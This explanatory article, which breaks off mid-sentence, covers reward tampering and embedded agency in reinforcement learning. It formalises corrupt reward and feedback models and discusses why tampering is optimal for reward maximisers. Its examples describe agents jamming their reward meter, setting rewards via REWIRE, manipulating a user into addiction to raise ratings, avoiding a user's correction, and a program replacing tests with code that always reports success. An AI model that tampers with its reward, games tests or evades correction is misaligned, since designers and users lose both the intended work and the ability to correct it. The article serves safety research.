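# Embedded and Cartesian framings of the reward channel

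## What is a reward channel, and what do "Cartesian" and "embedded" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The score arrives as a stream of numbers called rewards. The reward mechanism that produces them consists of sensors that register what happened, a program or person that scores it, and a place in memory that holds the result until the agent reads it. The reward channel is the path from that mechanism to the agent, or to the algorithm that trains it.

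In the Cartesian framing, the agent is separate from the world it acts on, and reward arrives through a channel the agent cannot alter. In the embedded framing, the reward mechanism is part of that world, so the agent's actions may affect it. Every deployed system is embedded, but standard reinforcement learning theory uses the Cartesian framing, largely because it keeps the mathematics simple. The difference matters because an agent that can affect its reward mechanism may be able to increase its reward without doing its task.

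### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard textbook account comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, whose third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes learning as a loop. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation it is in, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, the policy gives the probability of each action. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

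$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Often the agent does not see the state itself but receives an observation, a signal that depends on the state and reveals only part of it. For example, a robot's camera shows only one side of a room.

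A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces into one mathematical object, often written as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects future states and rewards.

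Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The learning agent inside it decides only whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. It bases this decision solely on whether the battery is high or low. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

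Suppose a search yields two cans on average, a wait yields one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose also that a search on a high battery leaves it high four times in five, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. Searching on a low battery then has an expected immediate reward of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-3) = -0.5$. A robot that always waits has an expected return of 10. The best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, which has an expected return of about 17 starting from a high battery.

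### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

This MDP gives the robot its can count as reward but doesn't describe how the robot counts cans. A real robot would need a counter, perhaps a sensor in the bin and a few bytes of memory, and it would carry that counter around the office along with its arm and gripper.

Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore usually much closer to the agent than the surface of the body. A robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware are part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Animals and machines presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always places this computation outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its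 ability to change arbitrarily".

This is a convention for building models. The modeller decides where to put the reward based on its purpose, which is to define a task, and not by inspecting the hardware. The diagram looks the same whether the can counter is a few centimetres from the gripper or in a locked room. Sutton and Barto acknowledge how much freedom the modeller has. They ask readers whether the boundary for someone driving a car lies at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of destination. They also note that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its environment computes reward.

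The word "arbitrarily" allows for an agent that influences its environment without fully controlling it, so placing the reward computation in the environment does not put it out of the agent's reach. Protecting it requires the further assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the secure feedback assumption. In a later chapter on designing reward signals, Sutton and Barto warn that in practice agents can find unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, some of them dangerous.

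### Alexei and Emmy

René Descartes held that mind and body interact but that each can exist without the other. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) borrowed his name for models that separate an agent from its environment in the same way. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are two separate computers. The environment sends sensory information to the agent, the agent sends motor commands back, and nothing else passes between them.

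Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", another word for Cartesian. Their formal example is AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent devised by Marcus Hutter.

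Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into; she has only an environment, and it contains her. Even her choice of action is one more fact about that environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents in Emmy's position:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels, because the world can affect them, and they can affect it, by routes that no designer laid down.
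- They are smaller than their environment, so they cannot store a complete and accurate model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves, which brings the risk of altering their own goals by mistake.
- They consist of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world, so whatever can alter or break other objects can alter or break them.

Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* illustrates the last feature with two events that could not happen in a Cartesian world: a person eating a psychedelic mushroom, which alters how they think as well as what they see, and a person dropping an anvil on their own head, which stops them from thinking.

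Alexei and Emmy also differ in their relation to a score. Alexei's points appear on the screen, but he cannot open the console that computes them. If someone pays Emmy according to the reading on a meter, the meter, the wire leading from it and the person who reads it are all part of her world. This is why *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts interference with reward as one of the problems of embedded agency.

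The reward channel is only one part of embedded agency, and studying it does not require a full theory of embedded agents. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, find the general subject bewildering and propose an intermediate step. Their partially embedded models place some parts of the system, such as the reward signal or the sensors, in the world but keep a fixed channel for actions. Most formal work on the reward channel uses models of this kind.

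### Two uses of "Cartesian"

"Cartesian" can describe a designer's model of a system or the system's model of itself. A researcher who writes down an MDP with a reward function that no action can change has made a Cartesian model, whatever the program later learns. "Cartesian framing" refers to this first use. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have the second use in mind when they describe AIXI as a dualist that "believes it is interacting with an environment from the outside". AIXI's calculations treat its policy as fixed, so they leave out the possibility that an event in the environment might overwrite the policy.

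Bensinger illustrates the difference with an agent, Alice, who exchanges single bits with an environment, Everett. Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her last bit, or reverses it. More hypotheses of this type would help her predict bits better, but none would cover the case in which Everett wipes her memory or smashes her. Bensinger then draws Everett as a robot doing just that. His picture of the pair is embedded, but Alice's picture of herself is still Cartesian.

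The opposite combination is also possible. An engineer may analyse a system as an MDP even though the system has learned that it runs on a computer and that its reward comes from a file on that computer. V_V, a reader of Bensinger's post, objected that any sufficiently capable learner would come to include itself in its model of the world, much as people start out as intuitive dualists and later accept that drugs and injuries change the mind. If so, an agent's self-model can change during learning while the designer's diagram stays the same. Many agents have no self-model to classify. Those that use the methods Sutton and Barto call model-free learn by trial and error, without building a model of the environment or of themselves.

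Recent writing on language models also uses "Cartesian" in an unrelated sense. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian agency" to mean the joining of a model trained to predict text with engineered software that lets it use tools. The term describes how such agents are built and doesn't specify whether they can reach their reward.

### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward from the intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward, also called the true reward, is the number that would encourage the task the agent's designer has in mind. The two can differ for more than one reason.

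Gaming means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the designer specified the reward, while leaving the reward mechanism intact. Majha and colleagues recount the standard example, in which a learning agent in a boat-racing game circled one spot to collect the same stray reward repeatedly and never reached the finish line. The game counted points correctly, but its designers had awarded them for the wrong thing.

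Tampering means influencing the reward mechanism or the reward channel so that the observed reward differs from the true reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that interferes with the sensor that counts the score. If a person does the scoring, that person is part of the mechanism, and the paper notes that the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm them.

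If the can-collecting robot earns a point for every can it picks up, it might game the rule by repeatedly putting down and picking up the same can. It might instead tamper with the reward by writing a large number into the memory where the count is kept. A better rule, such as a point for each can delivered to the recycling depot, would stop this gaming but not the tampering, because a robot that can overwrite the count doesn't need to satisfy the rule.

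Wireheading is the older term, and it comes from animal experiments. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. This directly produced the reward signal that food and water normally produce. Sutton and Barto report that the rats quickly learned to press the lever and kept pressing it frequently for long periods. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep.

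Writers on AI define "wireheading" more or less broadly. Majha and colleagues use it broadly, for an agent that corrupts any of its own internal parts, including its observations and beliefs, to obtain the maximum reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to manipulation of the measuring process and treats it as one kind of reward hacking, a broader term for getting reward in unintended ways. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, defines it most narrowly, as interference with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm, and uses separate names for changing the reward function and for feeding it false inputs. The word "tampering" covers all three of these kinds of interference.

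Gaming can occur in either framing, according to the same post. False inputs are possible wherever the reward function lacks access to the full state of the world, which also happens in Cartesian models. According to the post, only embedded agents can have their reward function or signal changed.

That last claim needs a qualification, as an example from Everitt and colleagues shows. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. It could do so even if it were as separate from the game as Alexei is and acted only through a controller, because the code that keeps the score is part of the game.

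## How does treating reward as an outside input hide tampering?

Someone modelling the *Super Mario* player could miss the bug in two ways. If they write the score as a fixed function of coins and progress through the level, no sequence of moves in the model can reach the code that keeps the score. If they add the console's memory to the state but still call the number stored there "the reward", exploiting the bug becomes the best way to play, and nothing in the model shows that anything is wrong.

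### A jammed meter

Suppose an agent has ten time steps. In each one it can work, idle or jam the meter that measures its output. A step of work is worth 1 to the designer, and any other step is worth 0. The agent's reward is the meter reading, which matches these values until the agent jams the meter. Jamming takes one step. The meter shows 0 for that step and 5 for every later step, whatever the agent does. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum.

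An agent that works in all ten steps has a true and observed return of 10. An agent that jams the meter in step one has an observed return of $0 + 9 \times 5 = 45$. Its true return is between 0 and 9, depending on how many of the remaining nine steps it spends working. All 512 possible sequences of work and idleness in those nine steps have the same observed return, so the observed reward gives the agent no reason to work.

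| Agent's behaviour | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Works for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Idles for ten steps | 0 | 0 |
| Jams the meter, then works for nine steps | 9 | 45 |
| Jams the meter, then idles for nine steps | 0 | 45 |

A designer who leaves the meter out of the model has a reward function with only three entries: 1 for working, 0 for idling and 0 for jamming. The best policy is then to work, so the designer concludes that the agent has no reason to jam. The model contains the true returns, but the designer wrongly assumes that the agent learns from them.

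A more careful designer adds the meter's condition to the state and defines the reward as the meter's reading. The result is a valid MDP, and it correctly predicts that a reward-maximising agent will jam the meter at once. But jamming is now the optimal policy, and the best achievable return has risen from 10 to 45. The model contains only the observed returns and no quantity that represents the designer's task, so it shows no loss when the work stops.

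The fault shows up only when both columns are present, and current research on reward hacking does write them separately. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use $R$ for the observed reward, $R^*$ for the intended reward, and $J$ for the expected return of a policy under either one. A change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

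$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

Switching from working steadily to jamming and then working meets both conditions, since the observed return rises from 10 to 45 and the true return falls from 10 to 9. If $R$ and $R^*$ were the same function, the two conditions would contradict each other, so a model with only one reward function cannot express the definition.

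The definition misses some tampering. An agent that used to idle and now jams the meter before working has raised both returns, so its change of policy doesn't count. The definition also covers gaming, as in Opryshko and colleagues' example of an agent that should have stacked blocks but learned to flip them over because its reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face.

### Proofs that tampering is optimal

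The jammed meter is a special case of a result that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves for any discount rate $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, one manipulating action is available in every state and always yields 1, and every task action yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Repeating the manipulation earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy could earn. Spending one step on the task instead loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in expected reward at that step, and later steps cannot make up the loss because no step can yield more than the 1 that manipulation already yields. The optimal policy therefore always manipulates.

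The paper also defines an intended reward, but the proof never uses it. If only the observed reward counts, the result is an ordinary theorem about which action is best. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a similar proof for an agent with an action called REWIRE, which sets all its future rewards to a fixed value. Under that paper's assumptions, choosing REWIRE earns strictly more reward than any course of action without tampering.

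These assumptions are strong, since manipulation is always available and always works. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, need much less. In their setting a supervisor gives each action a score $\delta(s, a)$, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate score. Some states corrupt the score by adding a constant $c_{s'}$, where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. A standard algorithm treats the corrupted score as its reward and so learns to choose

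$$\arg\max_a \; \delta(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s, a].$$

Suppose the supervisor scores the right action 2 points higher than a wrong one, but the wrong action is 10 percentage points more likely to lead to a state where corruption adds $L$ points to the reward. The wrong action has the higher expected reward if $0.1L > 2$, or $L > 20$. An unlikely corruption can therefore change the optimal policy if it is large enough.

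### Secure and accurate feedback

Standard reinforcement learning uses one symbol, $r$, for what the designer wants, what the reward mechanism supplies, and what the agent receives. This relies on the secure feedback assumption and on a second assumption that Kumar and colleagues identify, the accurate feedback assumption, which is that the feedback supplied represents the designer's true preferences. Inaccurate feedback makes gaming possible, and insecure feedback makes tampering possible. The feedback in the jammed-meter example is insecure but accurate, because an intact meter shows exactly what each step is worth to the designer.

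Both assumptions can fail in the same system. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an economy and receives a reward computed from unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. Even a long list of indicators will probably leave out things people care about, and the agent may game the reward by sacrificing those things to improve the numbers. It might also tamper with the reward by influencing how statisticians conduct their surveys, so that reported unemployment falls although nobody has found a job.

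The reward can also come from a person. Kumar and colleagues describe a digital assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant encourages the user to depend on addictive games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings may rise. Under a model that treats user satisfaction as a fixed reward function, this would be a success. Kumar and colleagues count it as tampering because they define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. That definition is a choice, and it is harder to apply than comparing two meter readings because people also change their minds for good reasons.

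The secure feedback assumption is often reasonable. Kumar and colleagues note that simulated training environments usually separate the reward channel from the simulated world, and that robots often work away from the computers that calculate their rewards. In these cases, a model without the meter leaves out very little.

### Reward as evaluation and reward as feedback

The single symbol also hides a difference in purpose. Designers use reward to judge how well an agent has done, while learning algorithms use it to update the agent. Researchers pointed out this difference well before applying it to tampering.

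Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observe that reinforcement learning theory is "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from requiring that rewards be bounded. They consider this a strength because it makes the theory general enough to account for the effects of addictive drugs and electrical brain stimulation, and a weakness because it postpones the question of where a good reward function comes from. This generality is also why the theory gives no grounds for faulting the behavior of Olds and Milner's rats, which were collecting reward efficiently.

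Singh, Lewis and Barto separate the two purposes by analogy with evolution. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, and a reward function guides its learning during that life. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function they found, which mostly rewarded actions the bird had not tried recently, the bird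 ate about 409.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call the usual practice "confounding" the designer's goals with the agent's. They define an objective reward for the designer and an internal reward for the agent, and ask when the two should differ. In a version of the corridor task where the bird can always see the worm, a separate internal reward helped birds that could plan only a few steps ahead. It did not help those that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

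Tampering gives a different reason for keeping the functions apart. Sorg and colleagues separate them because real agents have limited abilities, and they conjecture that this reason disappears for an agent without such limits. The agent in the jammed-meter example has no such limits, and its better planning only ensures that it finds the jam. Writing two reward functions is not enough to represent tampering. The bird's internal reward differs from its fitness, but nothing the bird does can change how either is computed.

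Kumar and colleagues separate the true reward from the feedback the agent learns from. The task designer defines the true reward, which is used only for evaluation and which the agent can neither see nor alter. The agent's builder chooses the feedback, which the agent sees and can influence. The builder may use the true reward function as feedback by running a program that computes it. The same formula then serves both roles, but the agent can tamper with the program's output without changing the standard by which the task designer judges the agent.

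### Why a plain MDP cannot identify tampering

The MDP that includes the meter has two states. In the first, one action earns 1, another earns 0, and a third, jamming the meter, earns 0 and leads to the second state, where every action earns 5. A can-collecting robot might instead be able to use one step to switch on a conveyor belt, which then delivers five cans per step whatever the robot does. This MDP has the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards as the one with the jammed meter, so we cannot tell from the MDP alone whether an agent has tampered with its meter or found a legitimate way to collect more cans.

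Everitt and colleagues state that one cannot determine in a standard MDP whether an agent tampers with its reward function. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the implemented reward function (the program or device that computes the reward in practice) and the conditions under which it should come to match the intended one. They define reward function tampering as influencing the implemented function by causing one of those conditions to fail.

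The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One floor tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, at either +1 or −1. A tile's value flips when the agent stands on it. The user wants diamonds, but the tiles initially reward rocks. Visiting the user's square sets both tiles correctly. A standard agent that plans optimally sets both values to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds. In a plain MDP, these tiles are just squares whose settings affect later rewards, much like a switch that opens a door.

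The conditions in this example are that the agent does not step on the tiles and does not walk around the user. An agent that avoids the user is therefore tampering, because it prevents a correction, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged. Visiting the user is not tampering, although the visit changes the reward function. Defining tampering as "any change to the reward function" would misclassify both cases.

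Tampering therefore depends partly on what the designer intended, which makes it hard to measure. Kumar and colleagues measure the difference between the value a feedback mechanism supplies and the value the agent reads, but they acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. Either dust or the agent could jam the meter, for example. The true and observed returns would differ in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires an account of what caused the jam.

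### "The agent maximised the reward it was given"

In a 2020 forum post introducing their work on tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that a common reply to examples like these "typically assumes the wrong framing". The reply is that the agent did nothing wrong, because it maximised the reward it was given. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes close to this view when it discusses an agent that exploits a memory error in its reward function to get an extremely high reward. It says that from the agent's point of view, this "is not a bug, but simply how the ...".

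Whether the reply is true depends on what "given" means. If it means the numbers the agent received, the reply is true of the jammed meter, since 45 is the highest observed return available. If it means the function the designer specified, the reply is false, because that function awards 1 for each step of work and the agent has collected at most 9 when it could have had 10. For the boat that circled for stray points in a racing game, the reply is true in both senses, because the designers had specified those points. The reply is therefore a fair description of gaming, but it describes tampering only if we ignore the function the designer specified.

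A defender could answer that the reward function is whatever the physical device computes, including a 5 whenever the meter jams. This definition is consistent, and the model with the meter uses it. But under this definition, "the reward it was given" no longer refers to anything a designer chose, so the reply cannot show that the designer asked for the wrong thing. The defender is right, though, that the learning algorithm has not malfunctioned. Uesato and colleagues likewise note that the policy succeeds by the algorithm's standard but fails by that of the agent's designer. A better optimiser would not help, because the current one is already optimising the reward it receives.

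Feedback alone does not determine what a trained agent will maximise. Uesato and colleagues describe two versions of a learning algorithm that receive the same feedback and differ in only one correction term, yet settle on different policies.

### How the diagnosis developed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists "environmental embedding" among six sources of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as coming from the environment, but the paper notes that people rarely take this idea literally. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, for instance in a sensor or a set of transistors. The paper concludes that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective.

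This passage locates the problem in the hardware, yet the paper classifies reward hacking as a case of designers specifying the wrong objective. The forum post *Reward Function Design* still uses that classification, grouping the boat race with a program that earns points for passing tests and replaces the tests with code that always reports success. Both earn a high score in an undesired way, but only the boat race is gaming. Fixing the second case requires tests that the program cannot overwrite.

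In 2019, Everitt and colleagues attributed the problem to the model rather than the hardware. They distinguished intended from observed reward because they questioned the assumption that a designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting reward amounts to completing the task. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues concluded that the MDP formalism cannot represent tampering because it assumes the agent cannot influence feedback. They proposed an extension, the corrupt feedback MDP, and built an accompanying simulation platform, REALab.

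This conclusion is slightly too strong. An MDP whose state includes the meter can represent jamming and predict when an agent will do it. But it has no second reward function, so it cannot represent the jamming as a failure.

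## How can the reward mechanism be written into the model of the world?

To represent jamming as a failure, a model needs two reward functions and an account of how actions can make them differ. One approach uses a corruption function, which distorts the reward in certain states. A later version distorts any kind of feedback, not only rewards. A third approach puts the scoring rule into the world, where actions can change it.

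### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from an ordinary MDP and add one function. Their corrupt reward MDP is the tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $T$ are the states, actions and transition probabilities, $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$. The new element is the corruption function $C$. It takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

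$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and returns the true reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. The jammed meter fits the same pattern once we divide its rewards by 5 to bring them into range. Its corruption function returns the true reward while the meter is intact and 1 from the step after the jam.

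This model treats the condition of the reward mechanism as a part of the world's state that the agent's actions can change. The agent cannot change the true reward function. It chooses its actions based on the rewards it observes, but the designer judges the agent's performance by the true rewards.

"Corruption" is broader here than "tampering". The paper also applies it to the boat race, where $C$ raises the observed reward on the loop the boat circles. It notes that one could drop $C$ and list two reward functions. Keeping $C$, however, gives the designer a place to state assumptions about how the two may differ.

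### Why no agent can learn under arbitrary corruption

An agent might know that its reward can be corrupt and try to work out the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is hopeless if any corruption function is possible. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than one that knew from the start which world it was in.

Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps either showering or baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for both activities. In one world, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, and the shower corrupts the sensor. In another, the true reward is 1 for showering and 0 for baking, and the kitchen corrupts the sensor. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for $k$ steps, its regret is $100 - k$ in the first world and $k$ in the second. Its regret is therefore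 at least 50 in one of the worlds, where the maximum possible is 100.

The general proof pairs every world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards are identical in both worlds. An agent that earns a true return of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world therefore earns $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns possible in the original world. The agent's regret is $M - G$ there and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Applying this to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

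Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state which kinds of corruption one assumes. They assume that the designer has made certain states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

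That assumption alone is not enough. The paper considers a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximise. The paper then constructs a set of possible worlds with $n$ risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which this agent's regret approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one that looks best, but the set includes another world with the same observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward. The agent can move freely and stay in any state, so its regret comes entirely from being unable to tell such worlds apart by their observed rewards.

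The evidence is poor because the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the sensor, no other observation contradicts the false reading. The paper's remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the same report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent learns only that state 1 shows 0 when visited and that state 2 shows 1, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

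In general, the agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority of the reports must be correct. This assumes that corruption depends on which state the agent is in, which fits faulty sensors better than a person with consistent biases.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues build on this model but allow feedback of any kind and let the agent ask questions. Their corrupt feedback MDP is the tuple

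$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p, f, r, \gamma, c).$$

The sets $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ again contain the states and actions, $\mathcal{D}$ contains the possible pieces of feedback, and $\mathcal{K}$ contains the queries the agent can submit. The initial state comes from the distribution $p$, and $f$ gives the transition probabilities. The true reward function is $r$, the discount rate is $\gamma$, and the corruption function is $c$. One time step runs as follows:

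1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The feedback provider answers with the true feedback, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The action moves the world to a new state, $S_{t+1}$.
4. The agent receives the possibly corrupted feedback, $\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$.

The corruption depends on the state that follows the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback about itself.

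The feedback function $\delta$ is not part of the tuple, because the agent's builder chooses it separately from the task. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the builder sets the query equal to the action and $\delta = r$. The builder could instead have $\delta$ return a demonstration of what to do in the current state, or an estimate of an action's long-term value. The same corruption function applies to any choice of $\delta$.

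Suppose the digital assistant that learns from its user's ratings can offer a reminder about a deadline or an addictive game. The user's idealised preferences give the reminder 7 and the game 2, but the game, once offered, puts the user in a state of mind that adds 6 to every rating. If the assistant offers the game and asks about it, the true feedback is 2 but the assistant receives 8. If it gives the reminder and asks about that, it receives 7, so the game looks better.

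This corruption still leaves some information intact. If the user rated both actions while hooked on the game, the ratings would be 13 and 8, which is the right order. Uesato and colleagues restrict their analysis to corruption of this form,

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,$$

where the amount added depends on the state but not on the query. Comparisons within a state survive, while comparisons between states may not. The restriction makes learning possible for an agent that asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. Without some restriction the earlier impossibility result applies here too. If a hooked user gave every action a 10, for example, the ratings would contain no information about what the user wanted.

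The two corruption models differ in scope. Kumar and colleagues assume that feedback is accurate when it leaves the provider, so their corruption function covers tampering and accidental damage but not gaming. The boat race fits the corrupt reward MDP but not their model.

### A reward function that actions can change

A corruption function describes what happens to the output of the reward mechanism. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues instead put the rule that produces the output into the world. They write the reward as $R(S_t; \Theta)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta$ stands for adjustable parameters, like the settings of a scoring program. The observed and intended rewards use the same formula with different parameters:

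$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

The intended parameters $\Theta_*$ are fixed. The implemented parameters $\Theta_t$ can change at every step, according to a probability distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The distribution depends on the action $A_t$ because the agent may alter the settings, and on the intended parameters because the user may correct the settings. It therefore covers both tampering and legitimate updates but does not distinguish between them. To distinguish them, the model includes the designer's conditions, which an agent breaks when it tampers, as a set of state-action pairs.

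This model is similar to the corruption models. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering with a function is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same numbers. We could include $\Theta_t$ in the state and define a corruption function that always returns $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Writing the parameters separately makes it easier to see that one action can change them and thereby affect every later reward.

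### Rocks and diamonds

The grid with rocks, diamonds and reward tiles, described earlier, is an instance of this model. It contains one diamond and two rocks. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The tiles start with these values reversed, and change only when the agent steps on them or visits the user. The reward at each step depends on the goal area's contents and the tile settings.

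| In the goal area | Initial tiles (diamond −1, rock +1) | Intended values (diamond +1, rock −1) | Both tiles at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond and two rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will aim for the 3 in the bottom right corner. It can get there by avoiding the user and flipping the diamond tile once, or by visiting the user and then flipping the rock tile. Both routes involve stepping on a tile, which breaks the designer's conditions. With all three objects in the goal area, the observed reward is $1 + 2 = 3$ per step and the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$.

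The initial tiles cause problems even without tampering. An agent that left them alone and never met the user would collect the two rocks, observe a reward of 2 per step and earn an intended reward of −2. This loss comes from the designer's mistake in the initial settings, which the user's correction is supposed to repair.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse this model with causal influence diagrams, which graph the variables in a decision problem. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

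In the diagram for a modifiable reward function, the agent's first action $A_1$ can affect the next reward $R_2$ by two paths:

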